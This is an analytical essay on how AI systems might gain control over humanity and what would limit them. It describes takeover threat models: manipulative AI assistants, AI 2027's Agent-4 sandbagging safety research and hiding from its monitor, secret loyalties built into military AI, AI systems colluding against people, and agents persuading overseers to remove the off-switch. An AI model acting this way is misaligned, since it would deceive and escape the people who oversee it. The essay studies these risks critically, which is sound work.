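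Under the cultural explanation, large numbers and shared knowledge are what matter, so it is a weaker objection to Karnofsky's argument than to the story of the lone genius. Karnofsky's argument also doesn't require guessing how far AI could surpass human ability. However, it assumes that people will run enormous numbers of AI systems and that these systems will act together against humans.

### Why don't the cleverest people rule?

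A common objection is that if intelligence brought power, the most intelligent people would be in charge, and they aren't. Few great mathematicians have held high political office. Some highly intelligent people don't want power, but the former world chess champion Garry Kasparov sought it. He tried to run for president of Russia in 2007 and gave up because, he said, nobody would rent his supporters a hall for the nomination meeting that the law required. If his opponents could influence the owners of the halls, they could stop him without being more intelligent than he was.

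The usual reply is that the differences between people are small. Everyone has a similar brain, one body and 24 hours in a day, so no genius has nearly the advantage over other people that people have over chimpanzees. A trait looks unimportant when it varies little within a group. Among professional basketball players, height is a poor guide to who scores most, although almost all of them are tall. Legg and Hutter make a related point about IQ. It only compares a person with other people, so they think it would be a poor scale for machines, some of which could perform many orders of magnitude better than others.

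This reply shows that the objection isn't a disproof, since evidence from the narrow human range can't rule out that a much larger advantage would be useful. But it gives no reason to think that power keeps growing with intelligence. A far more intelligent Kasparov might have found an owner willing to rent him a hall, or every owner might still have refused. The reply also makes it harder to use successful human geniuses as evidence that AI is dangerous.

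A second reply is that an agent can gain power by being useful, without defeating anyone. Companies give authority to accountants and managers because they do the work well. People already do something similar with machines, and Nielsen's examples include guided missiles, trading algorithms and the Soviet system Dead Hand. He says Dead Hand was designed to launch nuclear counterstrikes automatically if the country's leaders were killed, though other accounts say that a duty crew had to make the final decision. Trading algorithms contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010, when markets lost more than a trillion dollars in 36 minutes.

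None of these machines was intelligent in any ordinary sense. People gave them authority because they were fast or reliable, so we shouldn't expect people to wait for superintelligence before delegating important decisions. But the machines' authority was narrow. A trading algorithm can lose a fortune, but it can't use its role at a bank to gain control of a missile. An AI agent that could do most office jobs might hold many positions at once and use what it learned in one to gain influence in another.

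Power is also harder to take back from a system that people find useful. Nielsen doubts that people could simply turn off a harmful superintelligence, and compares the problem to shutting down Facebook and X. That would be difficult even if the platforms did more harm than good, because society depends on them in many ways and powerful interests want to keep them running. On a smaller scale, a firm whose AI system handles all its orders would have similar difficulty turning it off.

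The argument from usefulness is stronger than the argument from small differences because it relies on things people already do. It also shows how an AI system could avoid Kasparov's problem, which was that he needed help from people who had something to lose by giving it. People would give a useful AI system authority because they expected to profit.

### Who holds the power that AI brings?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that understanding AI's effects requires looking at power rather than intelligence. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment and distinguish it from a system's capability. They think human power comes mainly from tools and technology, and they treat AI as another general-purpose technology, like electricity or the internet, that adds to what people can do.

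In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that human labour won't be superfluous even with "superintelligent" AI (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). They expect people and organisations to keep most of the control, and more and more jobs to consist of controlling AI. They also expect AI to spread through important areas of life decades after it becomes technically capable, because institutions and regulators slow its adoption.

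The distinction is sound, and step 1 of Ngo and colleagues' argument depends on it. An AI system that is excellent at science still needs some way to turn science into control. But the distinction leaves open who would have that control. A lathe adds to its owner's power partly because it doesn't choose what to make. If a company asks an AI agent to choose its suppliers and negotiate with them, the agent has some power over the company, even though the owners keep all their legal rights.

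*Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, interprets Narayanan as expecting that AI could make most of the decisions that an executive like Apple's Tim Cook makes now, though the writer worries about having misunderstood him. If that reading is right, it matters a great deal whether Cook could still recognise a bad decision and reverse it, because having the final say would give him little control if he could no longer judge the AI's advice.

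Another critic argues in *AI is not normal technology* that AI isn't necessarily like earlier technologies just because its effects are gradual. This is right, because gradual change can still have unprecedented results. But Narayanan and Kapoor's point about speed is useful even if AI turns out to be unlike electricity, because slow adoption would give people more time to find out which decisions they shouldn't delegate.

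Nielsen also thinks power is the real issue, but he draws a much more worrying conclusion. He sees the danger as the power that advanced AI confers, whether people or machines use it. He thinks the better sceptical argument is that people would control AI through laws, norms and institutions, as they control other powerful actors. That argument works only if those institutions keep pace with AI systems, which he expects to be an enormous challenge.

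This disagreement is mostly about what would happen, and much less about values. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down the arguments that guests made on Lex Fridman's podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk from AI. Optimists and pessimists differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about what causes what, though the guests on one podcast may not be typical. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, for example, expects people to have AI assistants at least as smart as any AI system that tries to persuade them of something, and expects those assistants to block such attempts much as a spam filter blocks junk mail.

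If LeCun is right, an AI system that tried to gain power would face people with AI of their own, so being more intelligent than an unaided person wouldn't be enough. Karnofsky answers that a balance of power between AI systems doesn't protect people if the systems have different goals from people and are willing to coordinate against them. LeCun's argument requires people's AI assistants to stay on their side even when another AI system offers the assistants something better, while Karnofsky's requires the assistants to abandon their users at about the same time. Greater intelligence would make the assistants better at either protecting their users or conspiring against them.

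## What limits would the physical and social world impose?

An AI system that outthinks everyone would still have to act in a world it can't fully predict, where building things takes time, machines break, and people and other AI systems may resist. Any of these limits might prevent a takeover, delay it, or rule out only some methods. People on both sides of the debate tend to confuse these possibilities, for example by treating a reason for delay as proof that a takeover couldn't happen.

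### Chaos

In a chaotic system, such as the atmosphere, an error grows at a rate proportional to its own size. If a forecast starts with a slightly wrong temperature, the forecast wind will also be slightly wrong, which makes the next temperature more wrong, and so on. The error therefore multiplies by the same factor every day. A forecast stops being useful when the error reaches the largest one the forecaster can tolerate, which happens after a time T:

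T = (1/λ) × ln(tolerance / initial error)

Here λ (lambda) is the rate at which errors grow and ln is the natural logarithm. Because of the logarithm, multiplying the precision of a measurement only adds a fixed amount of time to the forecast. Suppose errors grow tenfold a day, so that λ is ln 10, or about 2.3 per day, and the forecaster can tolerate an error of one degree:

| Initial error (degrees) | Useful forecast |
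|---|---|
| 0.001 | 3 days |
| 0.000001 | 6 days |
| 0.000000001 | 9 days |
| 10^(−30) | 30 days |

Each thousandfold improvement in measurement extends a weather forecast by three days. No thermometer could be precise enough for a month-long forecast, because the random motion of molecules would swamp the measurement long before it reached that precision.

*Superintelligence is not omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) argues that chaos limits what intelligence can achieve in some fields. For example, weather simulations that look more than about 10 days ahead are less accurate than historical averages for the same place. Better instruments can't remove uncertainty at the scale of atoms, and in a chaotic system that uncertainty can soon affect large objects. Heninger and Johnson also think chaos in the brain probably makes some important human behaviour unpredictable, which would make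 it harder for a superintelligence to control a person precisely for a long time.

The formula holds for any level of intelligence, but it describes someone who measures once and then only watches. Commenters on the article replied that people cope with chaotic systems by acting on them repeatedly. In the example above, suppose an agent starts within 0.001 degrees of its target. After a day the error has grown to 0.01 degrees, and the agent reduces it to 0.001 again. If it does this every day, the error never exceeds 0.01 degrees, even though the agent's forecasts are useless after three days. Similarly, a manipulator doesn't need to predict what her victim will say next month if she can talk to him again tomorrow.

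This kind of steering only works while the agent stays in contact with the system, and opponents can interfere with it. One commenter noted that people can cancel the agent's pushes without being as intelligent, if they observe and respond faster than it does. Opponents can also deliberately make themselves unpredictable. The political scientist James Fearon, in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), imagines a general who chooses where to attack by tossing a coin in private. An AI system wouldn't have the information needed to predict the toss, so it couldn't know the choice until the general gave the order, at the earliest.

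Chaos therefore rules out a takeover in which a superintelligence calculates a long chain of events, makes one small intervention and waits. A takeover by small steps and corrections remains possible, although a system that has to keep watching and acting gives people more chances to notice it. Chaos also offers little protection against an attack that takes only minutes, because the attacker can forecast much further ahead than that.

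### Work that thinking can't speed up

Economists call what one more unit of something adds its *marginal return*. More pilots, for example, add little to an air force that has run out of planes. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), suggests thinking about intelligence the same way and asking what else a task needs. He lists five things that could hold back even a very intelligent system: the speed of the outside world, missing data, chaos and complexity, human constraints such as laws and habits, and the laws of physics. Cells, for instance, grow at a fixed speed, and particle physicists have many ingenious theories but too little data to choose between them.

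Time spent waiting for experiments and construction can limit how much faster thinking speeds up a project. Suppose a new weapon takes ten years to develop: eight years of thinking and two of waiting. If an AI system thinks 100 times as fast as people do, the eight years shrink to about one month, but the whole project still takes just over two years, so it goes only about five times faster. Even infinitely fast thinking couldn't get it below two years unless the system also found a way to shorten the waiting.

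Amodei expects AI systems to find such ways over time. They might run many experiments at once, or invent a laboratory method that replaces slow tests on animals. He also argues that slow experiments aren't the only thing that delays science. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. He thinks that with many more talented researchers, such discoveries could come at least ten times as fast. A commenter on a forum copy of *Machines of Loving Grace* found even this too cautious, and asked how anyone could be confident that most of Amodei's bottlenecks can't be avoided. Nobody can be confident of that, but this uncertainty isn't evidence that a way round them exists, or that an AI system would find it quickly.

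Economists call a similar problem *weak links*. A car with excellent parts but no brakes is nearly worthless, and an economy that automates most tasks can likewise be held back by the rest. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a model by Jones and Tonetti in which automation leads to explosive growth only if it removes every weak link. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts this with a model by Davidson and colleagues, in which growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. The models differ mainly in how long bottlenecks last.

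The same reasoning applies to AI systems that improve AI. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), progress slows if the share of research that only people can do shrinks too slowly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that research could also run short of data, or of computing power for experiments and training. These models suggest that a system is less likely to go from ordinary to overwhelming ability within days. They have little bearing on a system that already has the ability it needs, because taking control of existing banks and armies doesn't require economic growth.

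Some of the delays also wouldn't apply to a system that ignored people's rules. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* treats human checking as the last weak link, since the 1% of work that is essential human oversight could hold back the other 99%. But this only limits a system that waits for approval. Amodei acknowledges that the human constraints he describes assume an AI system that doesn't want to break laws or harm people. Someone developing a weapon in secret can skip the safety trials that a drug company has to run. Secrecy causes its own delays, though, because a secret project can't advertise for staff and has to hide its purchases.

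Fearon argues that building and adopting new weapons would also take time. Even if an AI system had a brilliant design for a drone swarm, people would have to build factories, and soldiers would have to learn to use the drones. Each stage involves thousands of small decisions by people with different interests and private information. This is a strong argument against sudden military dominance through new weapons, but a weaker one against hacking and persuasion, which use computers and institutions that already exist.

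Physical delays would slow a takeover, especially by routes that depend on new technology. How much this helps depends on what people do with the time. Two years may be enough to stop a system if people know it is trying to gain power, but they will probably help it finish the new factory if they believe the factory is theirs.

### Dependence on people

AI systems run on chips in buildings that need electricity, cooling and repairs. Making the chips takes specialised firms in several countries, including TSMC in Taiwan and ASML in the Netherlands. If the people who do this work died or stopped working, an AI system would have only the machines it already had, which would gradually fail. A system that expected this would have a reason to keep the workers alive, and the workers would have some power over it.

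Robots could eventually end this dependence, but by late 2026 they had barely reduced it. The market research firm Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 humanoid robots shipped worldwide in the first nine months of the year, according to Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). That is about one for every 130,000 working-age people. Most of the growth came from shops, amusement parks and other services, while factories and warehouses were still mainly running trials.

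Many of the robots that companies ship may not be doing useful work. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) quotes an estimate by Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, that buyers installed about 20,000 humanoids in 2025 but only a few thousand were working. He thought buyers wanted most of the others for entertainment. This is one businessman's estimate, reported second-hand on an investment site, but it fits what Counterpoint says about who buys the robots.

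The humanoid robots that work in factories are slow and do simple jobs. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* reports that a humanoid at a Chinese wheel-bearing factory takes 35 to 40 seconds to load a part, while a skilled worker takes about 15. The robot succeeds more than 98% of the time, but only after about 15,000 practice grasps. The same article puts harder work in car factories, such as assembling wiring, at least eight years away. Fixed robot arms can load a part in as little as 10 seconds, so counting only humanoids understates how much of manufacturing is automated. But fixed arms can't do jobs that require moving around, such as going to a substation to find out why the power has failed.

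Robot production could grow quickly. Tesla began making its Optimus robot on a production line in 2026, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, has set a target of 20,000 a week by the end of 2027. La Opinión's *Del prototipo a la fábrica* reports that this year's robots are staying inside the company for tests and that Musk still calls reliability a central obstacle. If Tesla met the target, it would make about a million robots a year, or one for every 5,000 working-age people worldwide.

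A study by the research institute RAND shows what full independence would involve. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). He and two colleagues started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively a threat to the survival of humanity. They then looked for ways in which AI could kill everyone:

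- **Nuclear war** would probably leave survivors, even if an AI system launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads. People are too numerous and too widely spread.
- **Disease** was a plausible threat. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could revive the species. A combination of pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone it reached, but an AI system would still have to find the communities that isolated themselves.
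- **Heating the planet** with carbon dioxide wouldn't be enough. A few hundred megatons of much stronger greenhouse gases would be, if an AI system could get them made without anyone stopping it.

Vermeer's team concluded that an AI system would need four things in every scenario: the aim of causing human extinction, control of the necessary physical systems, the ability to hide what it was doing and persuade people to help, and the ability to keep operating without people. It would need the last because it would still have to deal with the survivors after society collapsed. The team thought that someone might plausibly create a system with all four, perhaps by accident, but that none of the extinction scenarios could happen by accident.

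The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on such risks, objected in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that conquerors rarely need to kill everyone. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, about 0.01% of the Dutch population. The Observatory argues that an AI system could likewise take control first, and would then have as long as it liked to do anything else. It also points out that a system with stolen money could hire people to do physical work, so it wouldn't have to wait for robots.

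The Observatory is right that extinction is the wrong test for loss of control. But its percentage makes conquest look too easy, because the bombing came on the fifth day of an invasion by a large army. An AI system would have to find people to do what that army did. When Dutch railway workers went on strike in September 1944, the occupiers brought in their own railway staff, and the occupation lasted until the following May. Essential workers have power over a ruler, but they have less if the ruler can replace them, and using it takes courage and coordination.

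With the robots of 2026, an AI system that killed or lost its human workforce would almost certainly not last long. Dependence on people therefore nearly prevents a takeover in which machines replace humanity at once, but it doesn't prevent one in which people keep working for institutions that an AI system controls, either because it pays them or because they don't know it is in control. Such a takeover would be easier to reverse, at least until there were enough capable robots.

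### Nuclear deterrence

Governments could also resist by force, and nine of them have nuclear weapons. Fearon argues that these weapons would keep their deterrent effect even against a state with superintelligence. Before 1945, an invader that defeated a country's army could do what it liked with the population. A country with nuclear weapons can destroy the invader's cities even while its own army is losing. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet the United States can't safely invade it. An AI system that made its owner's army or economy ten times stronger wouldn't remove this deterrent.

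To escape deterrence, an attacker would have to destroy all of the other side's nuclear weapons before they could be used, or stop nearly all of them from arriving. Fearon thinks both are unlikely. To destroy them first, the attacker would have to find every submarine, mobile launcher and hidden store, and strike them at about the same time. If this took 1,000 independent steps that all had to work, and each had a 99.9% chance of working, the attack would have about a 37% chance of success (0.999^1000). For a 99% chance overall, each step would need to work 99.999% of the time. Backup equipment could help with breakdowns but not with a submarine that nobody had found. And because nobody can rehearse the whole attack, even a superintelligence would have trouble knowing whether its estimate of the odds was reliable.

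The defender could also respond by adding decoys and disconnecting its launch systems from outside networks. If missile defence became nearly perfect, the defender could smuggle small bombs into the attacker's country in advance, much as criminals smuggle drugs. Fearon accepts that such measures would themselves be dangerous. He also makes one large exception to his argument, for an AI system that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders. He isn't sure what anyone could do in that case.

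Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. They suggest that people wondering whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. This is a good reason to be less confident in any list of things a superintelligence can't do. But Fearon's argument depends on particular obstacles, such as submarines that are hard to find and attacks that nobody can test, and the gorilla comparison doesn't show how a superintelligence would overcome any of them. He also complains, reasonably, that if people may imagine a superintelligence having any ability that physics allows, no policy could protect anyone and there is little left to discuss.

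A more serious problem is that Fearon's argument is about states. He says he has no considered view on AI systems that threaten security by acting on their own. Deterrence requires an attacker with something to lose and a defender who knows where to strike. A misaligned system has no cities to lose. It might care about the data centres it runs in, but some of these could be in the defender's own country, and the defender's hospitals and banks might depend on them. A system that gained influence over the government of a nuclear state would have that state's weapons on its side. Nuclear deterrence probably prevents an AI system, or a state that uses one, from conquering a nuclear power by invasion, but it does much less to stop a system from gaining control through the people who already govern.

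### Rivals

Governments would also have to oppose an AI system together to stop it from taking control. Rendall and colleagues cite researcher Lukas Gloor's suggestion that a system could send copies of its code to foreign governments with little to lose, along with engineering instructions and a promise to help them dominate the world. Cortés similarly found allies among the Aztecs' enemies. A government that feared its rivals more than it feared the system might accept the offer, even if it suspected the system had its own aims.

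Other AI systems might resist too, even if they didn't care about people, because they would lose their chance of getting what they wanted if one system gained complete control. Tarsney's point that the temptation to seize power is weaker in a world with many competing powers also applies to them. New methods of attack may also bring new methods of defence. Fearon expects that an AI system that can find flaws in an opponent's software would be equally useful for finding and repairing flaws in one's own. Defenders would still need time to make the repairs, so a lead of a few weeks could matter.

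But rivals can also make deals. Suppose a misaligned system expects to get 10% of what it wants if it stays on people's side. Another system proposes a joint takeover that would give the first system 50% if it succeeded and nothing if it failed. The first system does better by accepting if the chance of success is above 20%, since 0.2 × 50% is 10%. If people could offer it 20% instead, the chance of success would have to be above 40%. People could also reward systems for reporting such proposals, which would make proposing a takeover riskier. These figures are invented, and nobody knows whether people could make promises of this kind that an AI system would believe. But the example shows that opposition from rival systems depends partly on how people treat them.

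Competition can also make matters worse. Rendall and colleagues warn that systems that don't prioritize gaining power may lose influence to those that do, so even a well-aligned system might not stay that way. They add that people and an AI system might each have a reason to strike first, even if both would prefer to cooperate, because each fears what the other will do. Under those conditions, poor odds would no longer deter a system, because one that expects to achieve little of what it wants by waiting may gamble on a small chance of success. A system that expects people to shut it down soon has the least to lose by trying.

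## By what routes could AI systems gain control?

To gain control, an AI system would have to overcome slow construction, dependence on human workers, armed governments and rival systems. Ngo and colleagues sketch two ways it might do this.

Ngo and colleagues sketch a route they call *assisted decision-making*, in which people use AGIs as personal assistants. The assistants manipulate their users' emotions and give them biased information, and the users trust them with more and more important decisions, including the design of better AGIs. Eventually the assistants effectively control large corporations or other influential organisations. Ngo and colleagues cite many users' romantic attachment to chatbots such as Replika as an early sign of AI's persuasive power.

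In the *weapons development* scenario, AGIs design weapons more powerful than any that people control, gain access to factories that can make them, perhaps by hacking or persuasion, and use them to attack or extort people. An early sign is an AI program for drug development that researchers repurposed to design toxins.

Both early signs concern only the first step of a route. Loving a chatbot doesn't mean putting it in charge of a company, and the drug program only produced designs on a computer, which people had asked for. The hardest step with weapons is probably getting a factory to make them before anyone intervenes. With assistants, it is moving from giving advice to having control, which requires that people can no longer recognise bad advice.

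The sketches also differ in whether people give the AI systems power, as in the assistants sketch, or the systems take it, as in the weapons sketch. The weapons sketch is close to the sudden takeovers in Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter. Ngo and colleagues connect the assistants sketch with a more gradual loss of control to millions or billions of AI copies. Many other alignment researchers worry more about this gradual loss than about a sudden takeover.

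### Sudden takeover

In a sudden takeover, a few AI systems get so far ahead technologically that nobody can stop them. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, use the common term *decisive strategic advantage* for a lead large enough to dominate the rest of the world militarily and economically. They set out the usual reasoning as follows:

1. AI systems take over the research that improves AI.
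2. Progress speeds up, because it no longer depends on how fast people can work.
3. The leading project pulls further ahead of the others, even if its lead was small at first.
4. It uses its AI systems to develop weapons and defences that nobody else can match.

Some people who accept this reasoning expect the project's owners to end up in charge. Others expect the owners to lose control of their AI systems, so that the systems have the advantage.

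The third step depends on speed. Suppose two projects improve at the same rate and one is eight weeks ahead. If AI systems double in ability every year, the leader's systems are about 11% more capable. If they double every two weeks, the leader's systems are 16 times as capable. Ability isn't really a single number, as the odds games showed, but the same lead in time can give a much larger advantage when progress is faster.

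The most detailed version of this route is one of the two endings of *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues. They call it one of many possible futures and made it as concrete as they could so that people could argue with it. It goes like this:

1. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI agents to write its code and then to do its research. By September 2027 it is running 300,000 copies of a system called Agent-4, which thinks about 50 times as fast as a person. Agent-4 now does most of the work on the company's computers.
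2. Training has rewarded Agent-4 for succeeding at tasks and for seeming honest, so its goals aren't quite the ones OpenBrain intended. It behaves well, and OpenBrain puts it in charge of cybersecurity and of designing its successor. This gives it control over much of the information that people would need to catch it.
3. An older AI system that monitors Agent-4 finds that copies do better at some safety research after it adds random noise to them, as if they had been holding back. The evidence is only circumstantial, and a Chinese company is two months behind. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6 to 4 to keep using Agent-4.
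4. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's interests. The US government uses the new AI throughout its armed forces and to advise policymakers, which gives the AI influence over institutions and weapons.
5. With the AI's help, the United States rapidly builds robots. Once there are enough of them, the AI releases a biological weapon that kills everyone.

Agent-4 never tries to escape from OpenBrain's computers. Kokotajlo and colleagues think escaping would probably do it more harm than good, because someone would eventually notice. They add that they could be wrong, since escaped copies could act without human approval. Agent-4 also doesn't attack until it has robots to replace the human workers it depends on. Until the last step, which is the only sudden one, people give the AI nearly everything it needs, much as they do in the sketch about assistants.

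In the scenario, Agent-4's copies do as much thinking as 15 million people (300,000 × 50), but they speed up research only about 50 times because OpenBrain doesn't have enough computing power for their experiments. At that speed, a two-month lead equals more than eight years of progress at the old rate. Many people doubt that AI could improve so quickly. If a tighter limit on experiments meant that research went only five times as fast, the same lead would equal ten months of progress at the old rate, and rivals would have a much better chance of defending themselves.

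Amadori and colleagues use the term *replacement doctrine* for the view of experts who expect slower progress. These experts think AI will do many people's jobs but won't produce military technology that lets one side defeat everybody else. If they are right, this route fails at the fourth step of the usual reasoning, however well AI systems do research.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors later moved their forecast for AI that codes autonomously from 2027 to the early 2030s, and their forecast for superintelligence to 2034, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. They shortened their forecasts again in 2026. Whether the route would work depends more on how fast AI improves after it takes over the research than on the year when that happens, so these changes are little evidence either way.

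The committee's vote could easily go differently too. In the scenario's other ending, OpenBrain switches to AI systems whose reasoning people can read and builds a superintelligence that serves senior company and government officials. Humanity avoids an AI takeover, but a small committee has power over its future.

Kokotajlo's team has since published a scenario it would prefer, *AI 2040: Plan A*. Rodriguez and Cox describe how the United States and China make a verified deal in it that delays superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo wants AI companies to be open about everything except their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained system. A US-China deal like the one in the scenario would remove the committee's main reason for ignoring the warning signs. But the two rival governments would have to agree to it and be able to detect cheating,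 and a scenario can't show that they would.

### Gradual loss of control

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes two processes of failure that could happen together. He thought failure would probably not be a sudden takeover by one powerful system.

One route arises because it is easier to train AI systems to pursue goals that people can measure. A police department, for example, can measure reported crimes more easily than actual crimes. An AI system trained to reduce reports might prevent burglaries, but it might also hide information or discourage victims from coming forward. Christiano expects similar problems when companies pursue profit and when legislators try to look as if they are helping their constituents. People would correct the measures for a while. As society became more complicated, they would need AI systems to make the corrections,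 and those systems would also be pursuing measurable goals. People would gradually lose their influence over money, information and institutions, perhaps without agreeing that something had gone wrong, because many of them would in fact be getting richer.

In the other process, AI systems seek influence and do well in training in order to get it, like the power-seeking systems that Ngo and colleagues describe. If developers gave more responsibility to systems that seemed well-behaved, they would also reward systems that were only pretending to be. Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce influence-seekers. If it often did, society might come to depend on so many of them that it couldn't recover if they all failed at once. A war or a natural disaster could then cause a few to stop cooperating, and others might follow. This could also happen without violence, with a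 general finding that an automated army ignored his orders.

Competition could push people to hand over control even if they could see the danger. Amadori and colleagues quote the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, who argued in 2023 that natural selection favours AI systems over people. He expects that AI agents that want to survive will persuade their overseers that an off-switch is an unnecessary liability. Selection could also work without persuasion. Suppose firms that let AI make their decisions start with 10% of a market and grow 20% faster each year than firms that don't. After 20 years they would have about 81% of the market, even if no firm changed how it makes decisions. If they grew only 2% faster, they would have about 14%. The argument therefore depends on human oversight being expensive, and a law that made all firms pay for it could remove the advantage.

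Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control even if AI systems never coordinate to seek power and each one does what its user asks. In their view, economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy. The more important reason is that these systems have always needed human work and thought. They describe how AI could weaken this dependence in each of them:

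- **The economy:** Workers in the United States receive about 60% of national output, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. If firms replace workers with AI, people have less money to spend and firms have less reason to make what they want. People lose influence over money and, eventually, over factories and supplies.
- **Culture:** Harmful ideas have tended to die out when they ruined the communities that held them. If AI systems create and spread most news, stories and advice, ideas can survive without doing people any good. People lose influence over information.
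- **States:** Governments need citizens to pay taxes, run offices and serve in the army. A government that taxed AI companies and used automated police could afford to ignore its citizens, as some oil-rich governments do. People lose influence over institutions and weapons.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that even if people notice the problem, using one of these systems to fix another can move the problem without solving it. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. That would prevent poverty, but people would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them. Companies could also spend their profits from AI on influencing politicians and public opinion.

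People might lose influence while remaining rich. In a worse version, AI businesses would outbid them for land and energy until people couldn't afford necessities. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models this version as a chain in which widespread AI use leads to job losses, which leave basic needs unmet. Because no single AI system causes the harm, much of the prevention would involve managing how society uses AI and making sure people's needs are met.

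This route neither supports the argument that AI agents would seek power nor depends on it. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, people could lose control even if developers succeeded in making every AI system obedient.

### Would people let it happen?

The philosopher Petr Jedlička thinks these accounts make people too passive in *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026). He objects that the gradual scenarios he examines, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, contain only feedback that makes the problem worse and leave out most of what people do when a technology threatens them, such as striking and forming political movements. English textile workers destroyed machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters have gone on strike over AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled, so they may be better at organising than the textile workers were. Jedlička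 also expects people who make their living from AI to defend it, which would lead to open conflict rather than a smooth decline.

He also doubts that AI would spread in the same way everywhere. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and the Chinese government has tighter control over how companies use AI.

Jedlička is probably right that people wouldn't lose control quietly or everywhere at once. But the textile workers lost, and he accepts that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived. Strikes work because employers need the strikers. If AI can do the work, a strike costs the employer much less, so resistance is most likely to succeed before people have lost much of their economic power. They would have to act while the harm from AI was still fairly small and its benefits were obvious.

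Differences between countries could help, because a country that kept people in charge would show others that it was possible. But Christiano expects countries that slow down to fall behind economically and militarily. Falling behind might be tolerable for a country with nuclear weapons, if Fearon is right that the weapons would still deter an invasion, but most countries don't have any.

### Ruling without people's cooperation

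Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is about people who use AI to seize power, but the same method would work if an AI system were giving the orders. Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to help. In August 1991, for example, the leaders of a coup in Moscow had the heads of the army and the KGB on their side, but their forces never stormed the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

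To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a plot needs 100 officers and each has an independent 2% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody exposes it is 0.98^100, or about 13%. If AI systems do most of the work and the plot needs only five people, that chance rises to about 90%.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways in which AI could remove the need for cooperation:

- A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. This might start innocently, with a rushed order for military robots that have to follow both the law and the head of state, and no clear rule about which comes first.
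- The head of an AI company could have its systems build secret loyalty to him into the next generation. Each generation would pass the loyalty on, until the armed forces were using systems that had it.
- A few people could keep the most capable AI systems to themselves and use them to plan a coup, develop weapons or take over military robots by hacking.

All of this requires AI that outperforms the best human experts at tasks such as strategy, persuasion and hacking, as well as robots that can do soldiers' jobs. Davidson and colleagues say today's systems are far from this. They think the danger is greatest if one project is well ahead of the rest, but still exists if several are about equally capable.

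The weakest step is probably getting disloyal systems into the armed forces, since generals and legislators have strong reasons to test what they buy. Davidson and colleagues accept that armed forces will be cautious but fear that rivalry with other countries will rush them into adoption. They also point out that a plotter might not need the whole army, since some past coups succeeded with a few battalions because other forces didn't intervene.

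AI could also make coups harder. Human officers decide individually whether to join a coup, but practically all copies of one AI system will make the same choice. They will help the plotter if the system is loyal to him and refuse if it reliably obeys the law. An army of law-abiding robots might therefore protect against coups better than human soldiers, who can be frightened or bribed. Davidson and colleagues recommend training AI systems to refuse to help with coups, buying military systems from several suppliers, and preventing any one person from commanding enough of them to seize power.

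If a plotter used secretly misaligned AI systems to stage a coup, he would bring them much closer to gaining control themselves. Davidson and colleagues think the coup might succeed for a while, until the systems took power from him. By then, few soldiers or officials would be left who could refuse to obey the systems.

### What the routes have in common

The table shows how each route could involve each lever of power. A dash means that the lever plays no clear part.

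| Lever | Assistants | New weapons | *AI 2027*, AI takeover | Gradual loss | Coup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Company budgets | Extortion | Government spending on robots | Income that once went to workers | Output that needs no workers |
| Computing power | Design of better AGIs | – | OpenBrain's research | Investment in AI instead of people | Exclusive access to the best AI |
| Information | Biased advice | Deceiving or hacking factories | Control of cybersecurity | News, stories and advice | Propaganda and surveillance |
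| Institutions | Large organisations | – | Advice to the government | Offices and courts | Officials who obey one person |
| Infrastructure | – | Weapons factories | Robot factories | Supply chains | AI workers who replace strikers |
| Weapons | – | New designs | Military AI, then a biological weapon | Automated police and armies | Robot soldiers |

In every route except new weapons, AI systems get most of their access because people find them useful. AI systems that design weapons might still persuade someone to give them access to a factory. A system that people had no reason to use would have to rely on hacking or force from the start.

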